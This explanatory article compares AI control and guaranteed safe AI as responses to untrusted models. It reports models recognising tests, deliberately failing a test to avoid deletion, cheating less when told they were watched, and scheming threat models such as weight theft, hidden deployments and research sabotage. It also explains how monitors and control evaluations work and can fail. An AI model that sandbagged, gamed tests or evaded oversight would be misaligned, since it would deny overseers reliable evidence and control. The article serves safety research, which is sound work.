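# AI control and guaranteed safe AI: two responses to models that cannot be trusted

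## What is an untrusted model, and what are the two responses to it?

AI control and guaranteed safe AI are two approaches to using a powerful AI model safely when its developer cannot check what goals the model has. Much AI safety research goes into alignment, which means training a model to pursue the goals its developer intended. The two approaches start from the possibility that alignment has failed, or that it has worked and nobody can tell, so they rely on safeguards outside the model. With AI control, the developer tests a set of safeguards on the assumption that the model is hostile. Guaranteed safe AI lets a model's output take effect only when there is a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, that the output meets a stated safety requirement. Researchers set out both ideas between September 2023 and May 2024.

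### Why good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims

A developer can find out what a model is able to do by giving it tasks. If the model writes a working program, it can write that program, whatever its motives. It is harder to find out what the model would do if it had the chance. A model that wanted something its developer would object to, and that understood its own situation well enough, would have a reason to behave well while being checked, because bad behaviour might get it retrained or switched off. Its test results would look the same as those of a model with good aims. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay from Redwood Research, the nonprofit that began the work on AI control, starts from the possibility that whatever behaviour a tester observes, the model is producing it to look aligned.

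A model is scheming if it deliberately hides its aims and undermines safety measures in order to gain power later. The term's usual meaning comes from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith describes a broader group of models that game their training, meaning that they understand the process training them and do well in it because of what doing well will bring. Schemers are the ones that do this specifically to get power for themselves or other AIs afterwards. He is worried partly because, if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would lead a model to do well, while the innocent goals that produce equally good results are much more specific. A developer looking at excellent results cannot tell which kind of goal is behind them. But the argument depends heavily on whether doing well in training is in fact a good way to gain power, and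 counting the goals a model could have does not settle which ones training tends to produce.

Experiments have shown only that models can often recognise a test and that this sometimes changes what they do. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a 2025 collaboration in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a chemistry test. A hidden note stated that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. When a line at the top of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure dropped to 7%. The same line lowered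 the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only slightly, from 57% to 53%. This is a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but someone who had run only the labelled version would have concluded that the model was fairly honest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to near the level of their US counterparts in a few months.

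Models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI relies on in its account of how it measures alignment. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable real situations taken from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, and so presumably treated the warning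 as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test and real cases only approximately and studied only six models.

Those models misunderstood the test rather than scheming, but the result still weakens the inference from behavior in a test to behavior outside it, as scheming would. Tests also cannot cover every situation a model will face. In a statement quoted in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI says it wants models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test".

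The evidence for doubting tests is therefore stronger than the evidence that today's models have something to hide. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review, found emerging support for strategic deception but rated the evidence on situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, as highly contested. The review predates the Codex and Fable 5.2 results, and it attributes the weak findings to immature testing methods rather than low risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes growing experimental evidence that models can distinguish tests from deployment, but finds too little evidence to determine whether today's tendencies would scale up into a loss of control.

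### When a model counts as untrusted

An untrusted model is one capable enough that its developer cannot rule out that it is working against them. The term describes what the developer knows, so a model with good aims is still untrusted if nobody can establish that it has them.

Until there is some fundamental breakthrough, Redwood Research knows of only one way to be confident that a model isn't scheming, which is to show that it isn't capable enough to plausibly scheme. Redwood gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of such a model. Deciding which models to trust therefore depends on measuring their capability. Any model that could be scheming is untrusted by default, and Redwood advises conservatively assuming that it is scheming. Redwood takes this attitude from company security. A firm that is serious about security can't prove that all its employees are loyal, so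 it limits the damage that a few disloyal ones could do.

This makes it hard to avoid the problem by using only trusted models, because the capable models that people most want for difficult work are the ones that can no longer be assumed trustworthy.

### Red teams, formal verification and safety cases

Both responses lean on methods that engineers and security staff had before there were any language models.

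A red team is a group of people, often aided by AI, whose job is to make a system fail. Redwood gives the example of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where the teams that guard the holdings keep searching their own systems for weaknesses because they assume attackers will exploit any that exist.

Formal verification is machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must do. Programmers have built a complete operating-system core, the seL4 microkernel, together with formal proofs of its properties. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) say in *Provably safe systems* that this took "gargantuan effort". Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and they point to a proof checker only 300 lines long. The result of the check also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, or why.

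A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car. Its maker might argue that a million miles without a test driver stepping in implies a failure rate of less than one per million miles on similar roads, but this conclusion could stop holding if other drivers grew more aggressive around such cars. A safety case can rest on tests, proofs or both, and whoever writes it has to state its assumptions so that others can challenge them.

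### The two responses

AI control aims to make safeguards hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. The developer first plans how to train and use the model. For instance, a weaker, trusted model might screen the outputs, people might review the suspicious ones, and the developer might strictly limit what the untrusted model can access. A red team then plays the part of a hostile model in a control evaluation. The team looks for strategies that would get past the safeguards and tries to train the model to carry them out, and the developer uses the results to estimate how likely an unacceptable outcome would be. The estimate depends on the model's abilities, not its goals, which is Redwood's main reason for thinking that developers can measure control when they cannot measure alignment.

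Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative safety guarantee. Roughly, the world model describes the system's surroundings, the safety specification defines what is acceptable there, and the verifier is a procedure for showing that the system complies. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating software from C into Rust. An AI model writes the new program, and the verifier has to show that it does the same thing as the old one and contains no security holes of specified kinds. A component called a gatekeeper would hold the program back until it passed that check. The guarantee can be a sound upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof of perfect safety.

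Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in a footnote to a later reply to critics that the two approaches target similar levels of capability. She added that both essentially try to contain a powerful untrusted system and get useful work out of it without necessarily aligning it first. The founding texts mostly support her view. Redwood do not expect control to work on arbitrarily powerful models; they have in mind the first models useful enough to substantially reduce the danger from their successors. Ammann also limits guaranteed safe AI to systems less capable than those that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that a checker can validate a safety proof whether or not the AI that produced it is aligned, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI at the centre of their scheme to remain uninterpretable.

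The similarity is limited, however. Several of the uses that Dalrymple and colleagues list, including driverless cars and household robots, call for protection against ordinary error as much as against a plot. And Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly keep neural networks, the kind of system that today's AI models are, out of deployment. They expect such networks to help discover algorithms and proofs, which would then be used in conventional programs that carry their own proofs. Control still deploys the untrusted model itself.

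### Who proposed them, and when

In September 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research in California, published "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That November, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Tegmark found that three other researchers had similar plans: Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body. The four say that meeting was a key cause of the joint paper that followed.

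Redwood Research published its first control paper, by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, at the end of 2023. The paper tested control techniques in a simple programming setting, and Redwood soon followed it with an essay making the general case for control. At that time, Redwood knew of no other research that explicitly demonstrated a control evaluation.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* came out in May 2024 with 17 authors. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting. Besides the Bletchley group and Omohundro, the authors included Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley, Christian Szegedy of the AI company xAI and Jeannette Wing of Columbia. Within the year, Andrew Dickson wrote about the limits of formal verification for AI safety, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given feedback on the paper, gave a talk arguing that formal verification was overrated. Omohundro replied that it was underrated. In a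 longer reply, Ammann argued more modestly that nobody could promise the approach would succeed but that it deserved serious investment.

Both ideas have since entered mainstream safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its research directions include monitoring smarter untrusted systems with people and weaker trusted ones, and also quantitative verification, though it says current verification methods are not "common or practical for frontier AI systems". This concession is notable because Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who co-authored the guaranteed safe AI proposal, were on the steering committee.

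### What they disagree about

Neither group set out to refute the other. Redwood was comparing control with alignment when it called control the more tractable option for the following eight years. Dalrymple and colleagues want a portfolio of efforts that includes both tests that take little effort and guarantees that take a lot. The two approaches compete when a developer has an untrusted model ready and must decide what to require before turning it on.

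One disagreement is over what evidence is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues object that a red team can always miss something. They note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its precautions within a day. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that failures became rare once engineers had a deeper theory. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a bridge, an untrusted model might try to pass its tests. Redwood accepts that no control evaluation can give complete confidence, but thinks a developer can still learn a great deal from a failed search for attacks, provided the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the model would be.

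They also differ on what people can build in time. Redwood argues that controlling the first transformatively useful models needs no fundamental research breakthrough. Guaranteed safe AI needs world models and specifications for settings that don't yet have adequate ones, and its proponents are counting on AI to speed up much of the writing and proving.

A company under competitive pressure has a reason to avoid safety measures that add expense, reduce speed or make a model less useful. Researchers call these losses a safety tax. Redwood looks for safeguards that give up little of the model's usefulness and that a company could adopt now. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers must repeat rigorous testing for every new model, whereas verification methods, once they exist, could check the next model at a much lower cost. Tegmark and Omohundro would rather not depend on developers'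 willingness. They want the law to require makers of powerful hardware to build machines that will not run code without a proof of compliance.

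## What does AI control try to achieve?

In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), an interview with two Redwood researchers on the AXRP podcast, the host distinguishes control from alignment. Alignment tries to make sure that AI systems don't want to cause harm, while control tries to make sure that they couldn't take over the world even if they were trying to.

### Two lines of defence

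Redwood Research describes alignment and control as two lines of defence against scheming. When a developer has worked on both, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail.

Multiplying two probabilities makes it clearer what each contributes:

chance of a catastrophe from scheming = chance that the model is scheming × chance that the safeguards fail if it is

Alignment research tries to lower the chance that a model is scheming, and control research tries to lower the chance that safeguards fail against a model that is. If the first chance is 25%, which is Carlsmith's estimate, and the second is 10%, the chance of a catastrophe is 2.5%. The 10% figure has to measure how the safeguards perform against a scheming model, because a monitor that catches nearly all of an honest model's mistakes may do badly against a model that chooses when to misbehave.

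Redwood judges safeguards only by the chance of an unacceptable outcome if the model is scheming. Its examples of such outcomes are a model copying its weights (the numbers that make it up) off the company's servers, or hacking the company's data centre. If that chance is low enough, the company is protected against scheming even if its alignment work failed completely.

Redwood thinks that companies could, with substantial effort, build safeguards that work for a certain range of models, even though AIs will be very powerful collectively and scheming AIs would hide, collude with one another and sabotage the safeguards. It therefore thinks control deserves at least about as much investment as alignment. People who worry about AI takeover had rejected similar ideas before. Machine-learning researchers who first hear about the risk often reply that developers will simply keep the systems under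 control, and Redwood agrees that the usual versions of this reply fail because they ignore AIs' collective power and what scheming AIs would do.

### The comparison with disloyal employees

Redwood's comparison with a company that may have disloyal employees also gives AI developers a procedure to copy. When a company makes a change that affects its exposure, such as launching a new service, its security team lists the plausible attackers, including outsiders and any contractors, customers and employees who are secretly working for someone else, and the resources each would have. For each kind of attacker, the team then argues that certain core properties, such as the weights never leaving the servers, would survive even the best attack available. Redwood wants AI companies to make the same kind of argument about their models.

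In some respects a model is easier to guard against than a spy. A developer can record everything it does, limit what it remembers, replay the same situation many times and show it fake opportunities to misbehave, so that it can rarely distinguish real opportunities from fake ones with confidence. A model may also get only one attempt, whereas hackers can learn from a failure and try again. Even so, Redwood thinks an AI company probably faces a harder security problem overall than Coinbase, which Redwood uses as an example of good security.

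The comparison also fails in a more worrying way, which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind calls correlated misalignment in her talk *AI Control*. Human employees are different people, so one being disloyal doesn't mean the others are. But a company will tend to use whichever model is best at software or machine-learning engineering for most of its internal work. If that model is misaligned, so is a large part of the company's AI workforce. Safeguards that assume a few traitors among many honest colleagues would not be enough, and having copies of a model check each other's work helps only if something stops the copies from cooperating.

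### Measuring abilities instead of motives

AI companies already test models for dangerous abilities. METR, a testing organisation, investigated whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could copy themselves and keep running without human help. If a model can't do anything very dangerous, it is safe without any safeguards. Once models start to show dangerous abilities, the developer needs a different argument that they are safe. A control evaluation tests more specifically whether a model can get past one particular set of safeguards and cause an unacceptable outcome. Redwood treats the older tests as the special case in which the developer has no safeguards.

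AI control also depends heavily on where capability tests set the line between trusted and untrusted models, because trusted models do much of the guarding. A central assumption for Redwood is that GPT-4 isn't scheming, although it might make errors or fall for tricks. Redwood would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were secretly colluding.

Redwood's control evaluations rely as far as possible on evidence that a model is unable to do something. A developer might instead argue from the model's internal structure, or from how its training usually generalises, but such arguments could rest on false assumptions about what scheming models are like. The rule is sensible, but a model that deliberately failed the tests, as o3 did in chemistry, could still be classed as trusted. Redwood accepts that developers must measure abilities in a way that holds up against sabotage,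 and expects this to be possible for early models.

### Why catching a model counts as a success

Control aims to keep a scheming model from causing a catastrophe before the developer catches it. It doesn't require that the model never try anything. In a control evaluation, the safeguards succeed if they expose the red team's attack, even if they don't prevent the attempt.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* explains the value of catching a model, which means seeing it do something that is strong, direct evidence of scheming, such as several copies cooperating to plant a flaw in security software and then exploit it. A developer that only had a suspicion then has evidence, and can stop using the model, study what it did or try to persuade governments to act. People who work on alignment often point out that a single failure of safety measures at a bad moment might do irreversible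 damage. Redwood notes that a scheming model has a similar problem, because one failed escape could ruin its chances of ever succeeding.

The simplest plan is to shut the model down once it is caught scheming. Redwood admits that this may look like an absurdly weak thing to ask of a company, but wants companies to commit to it in advance. This is because many people will oppose a shutdown when the time comes, and customers may have contracts that penalise the company if the model is unavailable. Redwood argues that a company might deploy a model despite the risk of having to shut it down because it thinks scheming is unlikely. If the company started from Carlsmith's 25% estimate and later evidence lowered it to 10%, it might reasonably pay for ways to catch a schemer, but not invest heavily in ways to keep using one safely once caught.

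This plan only works if catching a model changes what people do. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, a later essay, considers cases where it doesn't, including the extreme case where evidence of scheming has no direct value and developers knowingly deploy a scheming model. The earlier essay had called this "a really scary position to be in" and suggested that, ideally, the law would forbid it, at least without permission from outside the company. So when Redwood counts catching a model as a success, it is partly predicting how companies and governments will respond, and a control evaluation can't test that prediction.

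### Which models control is meant for

Redwood uses three terms to describe the models that control is meant for. It calls a model "very dangerous" if it could cause an existential catastrophe if no countermeasures were taken. A model is "transformatively useful" if it could substantially reduce the risk from later models, probably by making research and some other tasks much faster, perhaps by a factor of 30. A model is "uncontrollable" if it is so good at evading safeguards or sabotaging evaluations that controlling it isn't feasible. Redwood expects companies to build models that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before they build any that are uncontrollable. During that period, companies could use the dangerous models to help make later ones safe.

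The first useful models will probably also be dangerous. Redwood has in mind work such as aligning stronger systems, finding security holes and detecting rogue AIs. To do this work, a model must be able to make complicated plans, write software and understand its own situation, and the same abilities would help it survive and gain power on its own.

It is less clear that such a model would still be controllable. Redwood worries most about a model so far beyond people at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results that a human team couldn't understand its actions even after months of study. Redwood thinks companies can probably avoid this in early models, because the most useful tasks don't require such extreme skills and a model's abilities in these areas should mostly rise along with its general ability. But it says it has only a few data points on how AI abilities compare with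 human ones. For models without extreme skills, Redwood admits that its optimism is hard to justify briefly. Every safeguard it has thought of would fail under some conditions, and its optimism comes mostly from thinking through many cases, so readers who haven't worked through the same cases have to take some of this on trust.

Control relies on people and trusted models to do the checking, so it eventually stops working when the most capable model gets too far ahead of them. At that point, it is no longer practical for them to check its work, and they can't reliably tell whether the safeguards still hold. The company would then need something else, most obviously alignment that works. If a company keeps building stronger models as fast as it can, it could reach this point less than a year after it gets its first transformatively useful one. Redwood expects the leading companies to be one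 to three years ahead of the others by default and hopes they will use that time to hold back.

Redwood also argues that holding back delays research less than it seems to. Suppose that the safeguards take three months to set up, and that the research needed to make all earlier safety work obsolete would take 30 years without AI. With a model that speeds up research 30 times, setup and research would together take a year and three months. With one that speeds it up 3,000 times, the research would take a few days, but setup would still take three months, and the model might be much more dangerous.

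### Wentworth's objection: most of the danger is elsewhere

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, accepts these limits and concludes that control is aimed at the wrong problem. In his simplified story, companies first build early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people, and later build superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody has solved some hard technical problems beforehand. Control research addresses deliberate scheming by the early AI. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that such scheming succeeds, but thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence. In his view, the early AI should be judged by whether it solves the problems that superintelligence will bring.

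He expects it to produce slop instead, meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In the story he considers most typical, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI isn't scheming, and it gives a plausible answer that the company can't test without building a superintelligence and risking everyone's lives. The people checking the answer have only worked on aligning near-term AI, so they approve it. In other versions, the AI flatters the team by arguing that their favourite ideas will work, or a large organisation carries out a dumbed-down version of a good plan. Correctly establishing that the AI isn't scheming wouldn't make its answer any better. Adding more generations of AI between the near-term AI and the superintelligence doesn't help much, because each would have to get the next one to solve the same problem.

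A commenter asked whether the company could also test its AIs on problems with checkable answers, such as long-standing puzzles in physics or biology. Someone replied that success there wouldn't carry over to alignment. AIs already do their most impressive work in areas like mathematics and programming competitions, where answers are easiest to check, but when answers are hard to check, training rewards whatever the evaluators are inclined to like.

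Buck Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described control's main limitations reasonably well, but that they were no reason to give it less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thinks it is clearly good to stop early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research, and he feels that the burden of proof is partly on anyone who would ignore the problem. He counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, although Redwood had mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing catastrophes. He considers getting useful research out of a model that isn't scheming a separate problem, which he would also like people to work on. Shlegeris concedes a good deal here, because Wentworth's typical story is about a model that isn't scheming. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their disagreement without arguing it out. Wentworth thinks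 that scheming in early AI is unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris thinks the opposite.

Another commenter put numbers into Wentworth's model, with a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. The commenter assumed that an extra billion dollars would roughly double the odds of surviving early AI if spent on control, or the odds of surviving superintelligence if spent on alignment. The chance of surviving both starts at 0.9%. Spending the money on control raises it to 0.95%, and spending it on alignment raises it to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both are worth billions, so the model isn't really a case against control. But the gain from alignment is 18 times as large, which is close to Wentworth's point. Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed 99% risk. If the risk from superintelligence were 20%, the same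 assumptions would make alignment only about twice as valuable as control. People who disagree about control may therefore mostly be disagreeing about how dangerous superintelligence is.

Some critics in the same discussion worry that if control worked, companies might use controlled models to speed up work on superintelligence just as much as work on alignment, and that alignment would never catch up without some agreement to pause. A Redwood author replied that Redwood has never recommended control without other plans and wants companies to be very wary of building wildly superintelligent AI. Another defender hopes to use controlled models to develop trustworthy AIs that are capable enough to replace human safety researchers without being superintelligent. One critic called extracting work from large numbers of misaligned AIs under constant surveillance a potential moral horror. A defender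 of control sympathised, but thought the methods he had in mind didn't really wrong an AI, unless frustrating its desire to take over is wrong.

### Kulveit's objection: control could hide the warning signs

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, worries about what happens when control succeeds, though he offers his argument mostly as a guess about what will happen. If alignment is going reasonably well, control makes little difference. If alignment is failing, he thinks the rest of society would have stopped most of the AIs that control stops, since no single agent can easily overthrow a large state. Society would have suffered a moderate disaster along the way, which could have frightened governments into acting. With control, the company catches the problem privately and, he expects, announces that its safety systems worked as designed.

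In the discussion under the essay, he compares control to a dam that can hold floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the 50-year flood. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also mentions aviation, where governments acted only after people died, even when people in the field already knew about the faults. He thinks containment based on formal methods or theory is more likely to keep working as models get stronger, so his objection applies less to guaranteed safe AI.

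Greenblatt takes the concern seriously but doubts that it makes control harmful overall. He would be surprised if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. He also thinks a capable schemer would do things nobody outside the company would notice, such as running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, sabotaging work or manipulating people, so without control there might be no evidence at all. He thinks waiting could produce a much stronger public reaction only if an AI escaped, and he expects AIs to avoid obvious damage until they have a plausible chance of winning.

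Kulveit answered that it matters whether a company's safety team or the public gets the evidence, and asked whether Greenblatt really expected any company to shut down because it had caught its model sabotaging something. He also thinks even quite clever AIs would make mistakes when trying to stay hidden, so incidents of every size would come to light, and he would rather they involved less capable systems. Greenblatt asked whether Kulveit would then favour releasing the weights of very powerful AI to everyone, since that would produce even more incidents. Another reader said that knowingly letting the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe seemed "naïvely evil". Kulveit replied that he wasn't advocating that anyone deliberately create such disasters.

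Kulveit's doubts about companies are hard to dismiss, and Redwood takes a similar possibility seriously in its later essay on schemers that nobody shuts down. But if companies will keep quiet about what they catch, the more direct remedy is to make them report it. Governments have begun to move in this direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a Californian law, SB 53, that sets requirements for incident reporting, though it says it is too early to know what effect such rules will have.

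### Where developers and public bodies stand

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published an AI Control Roadmap for the agents it uses internally. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe alignment as the company's primary defence and control as an additional layer that treats the agents as potentially misaligned. They also use the insider comparison. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the plan assumes for security purposes that a powerful agent could be actively trying to evade oversight. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026) lists the threats the plan is meant to counter, including an agent setting up a hidden, unmonitored deployment, quietly degrading safety research, and stealing model weights or destroying critical assets. The safeguards become stricter as models get better at avoiding detection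 and causing harm.

The company has used a prototype monitoring system to review a million coding tasks. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events it flagged came from agents that misunderstood their instructions or were too eager to reach the user's goal. This partly answers Wentworth, because monitoring meant for hostile models also catches ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting data by accident. Monitoring probably wouldn't catch a subtly wrong research result, since the agent's behaviour wouldn't look suspicious. The finding is also weak evidence that the agents have good aims, because any schemes the monitor missed would not be among the flagged events.

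DeepMind's version of control involves less suspicion of the model than Redwood's. Shah and Flynn compare control to a driving instructor who trusts the student but has a second set of controls, and they describe giving agents more permissions in response to verified good behaviour. This makes sense for an agent that only makes unintentional mistakes, but a scheming model would behave well to get those permissions.

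Among other developers, Anthropic has published sabotage risk reports, including a pilot in 2025 and one on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, both cited in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies, which explain how each company plans to identify and respond to serious risks. Google's framework lists misalignment as a risk, and those of xAI and the South Korean company Naver list loss of control. Six others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, cover related risks such as AI that improves itself or acts autonomously. Those of Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere list none of these risks. A company whose framework names misalignment hasn't necessarily committed to AI control, and no standardised external audits check whether companies follow their frameworks.

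Public bodies support research on control but don't treat it as ready. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for control and alignment methods that hold up when a model tries to undermine them. It uses "control" mainly in the engineering sense of managing a running system to get a desired result, so its chapter on control covers much more than Redwood's programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI control as a nascent field. It also notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some of the doubters expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, but this would work against a scheming model only if developers had built monitoring that the model couldn't get around.

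## What does guaranteed safe AI guarantee?

A control evaluation shows how well safeguards stood up to the attacks that a red team could think of. Guaranteed safe AI aims to make a claim about every situation that a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings allows, including ones nobody thought to test. The claim is that if the description is right, the chance of harm, as people defined it in advance, stays below a stated limit.

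### The definition

In their May 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI by setting one condition for each of the three components. The specification must express which risks society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, if feasible, should do so by including more possibilities than could really happen.

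An appendix formalizes this. A policy, π, describes the AI system's external behavior. It takes all the system's past observations and actions and returns the probabilities of its next actions. A world model, m, takes the current state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification, ψ, assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that somebody gets hurt. The verifier computes ψ(π, m) or a range that contains it, and the system qualifies if the result is within permitted limits.

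The policy describes only behaviour, so this definition doesn't refer to what the AI wants or how it reaches its answers. The guarantee covers a system's outputs and their effects, while the inner workings of a large neural network may stay as opaque as before. The approach suits untrusted models because, if the verifier has shown that a particular output can't cause harm, the motives behind it matter much less.

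### The world model

Without a world model, a verifier can only check how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could show, for instance, that a small change to a photograph never alters the label an image classifier gives it. Physical safety depends on what happens after the system produces an output, so to verify safety, the verifier also needs a mathematical description of what happens then.

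The description can be incomplete, as long as it covers what would follow from a given output in enough detail to express the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that translating a program from C to Rust requires little more than limits on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can and can't do. A driverless car needs models of the rest of the car, the road, the weather and everybody nearby. For a system that diagnoses diseases, they ask for a model of the human body.

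Engineers have written adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, the paper suggests having language models write programs that describe them, or learning a model from data. It ranks the options from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no world model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can look inside. By level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 there is a proof that it faithfully simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

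People are hard to predict, and an accurate model of a person would itself be a powerful AI. The paper instead proposes listing what a person might do, without saying how likely each action is, and having the verifier check them all. For example, a pedestrian may stop, walk on or turn back, and a self-driving car has to be safe in each case. The most disputed part of the proposal is whether this can work in open-ended settings.

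### The safety specification

The world model provides the vocabulary for the specification, which sorts possible futures into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives an example that looks roughly like this:

probability that someone comes to harm with the AI acting, and would not have if it had done nothing < 1 in 10,000

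To evaluate this, the verifier needs to run the world model twice under the same circumstances, once with the AI acting and once without it, so that people who would have had an accident anyway don't count against the AI. The formula also needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event harms somebody if it causes an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. They admit that putting this definition into a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

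The paper requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise stops there. The rewards that developers use to train AI systems may have no upper limit, in which case the system can always gain by optimising further.

Experts can write narrow specifications by hand, as engineers who design automatic controllers routinely do. For broader ones, AI systems could draft the parts and people could audit them. The paper's scale for specifications ends at level 7, with one that encodes everything humans might want in every context, but few uses need one that broad. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can also help. For example, people can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly what it means to recognise one in a camera image.

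A proof covers only what the specification states. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that, for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch computer using that code could have met their specification.

### The verifier

The verifier takes the AI system, or one of its outputs, together with the world model and the specification. What it hands over is the guarantee, often with a certificate that others can check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of what they deliver:

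| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to reach more cases |
| 4 | Adapts its tests to the system's responses, trying to fool it |
| 5 | Does the same while also watching the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would reach every possible input if it ran forever |
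| 7 | Combines this with the methods of level 5, and can start where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | Also has a formula for how much it has left uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | Establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does this with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only verifier levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Up to level 5, a result of no failures means only that the verifier's own tests found none. Levels 6 and 7 guarantee full coverage in the limit, but any run has to stop at some point, and there is no way to tell how much it has missed by then. Level 8 provides a way to tell. At level 9, the true probability of failure is no higher than the stated one, as long as the world model is right. Level 10 adds convenience more than safety, because people who trust a simple proof checker don't need to follow the proof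 themselves.

The paper describes level 4 as a form of automated red-teaming. A control evaluation would therefore rank well below level 8, no matter how skilled its red team is. But the scale measures only the verifier, so a level 9 proof about a badly wrong world model could be less useful than a week of good testing on the real system.

The definition is also looser than the scale, because it accepts a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited computing, the kind levels 6 and 7 provide. A developer could meet the definition without having what the same paper calls a strong guarantee, so the label "guaranteed safe" doesn't show which kind a system has.

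### Proofs, bounds and estimates

The example of a water tank shows the difference between the kinds of guarantee. The water level must stay at or below 100 cm. An AI system controls a pump that adds u cm a minute, and according to the world model, rain adds between 0 and 2 cm a minute.

Suppose the AI proposes to run the pump for one minute. If the present level plus u plus 2 is at most 100, the tank can't overfill in that minute. This proof covers every amount of rain the world model allows, including amounts between 0 and 2 that no tester would try.

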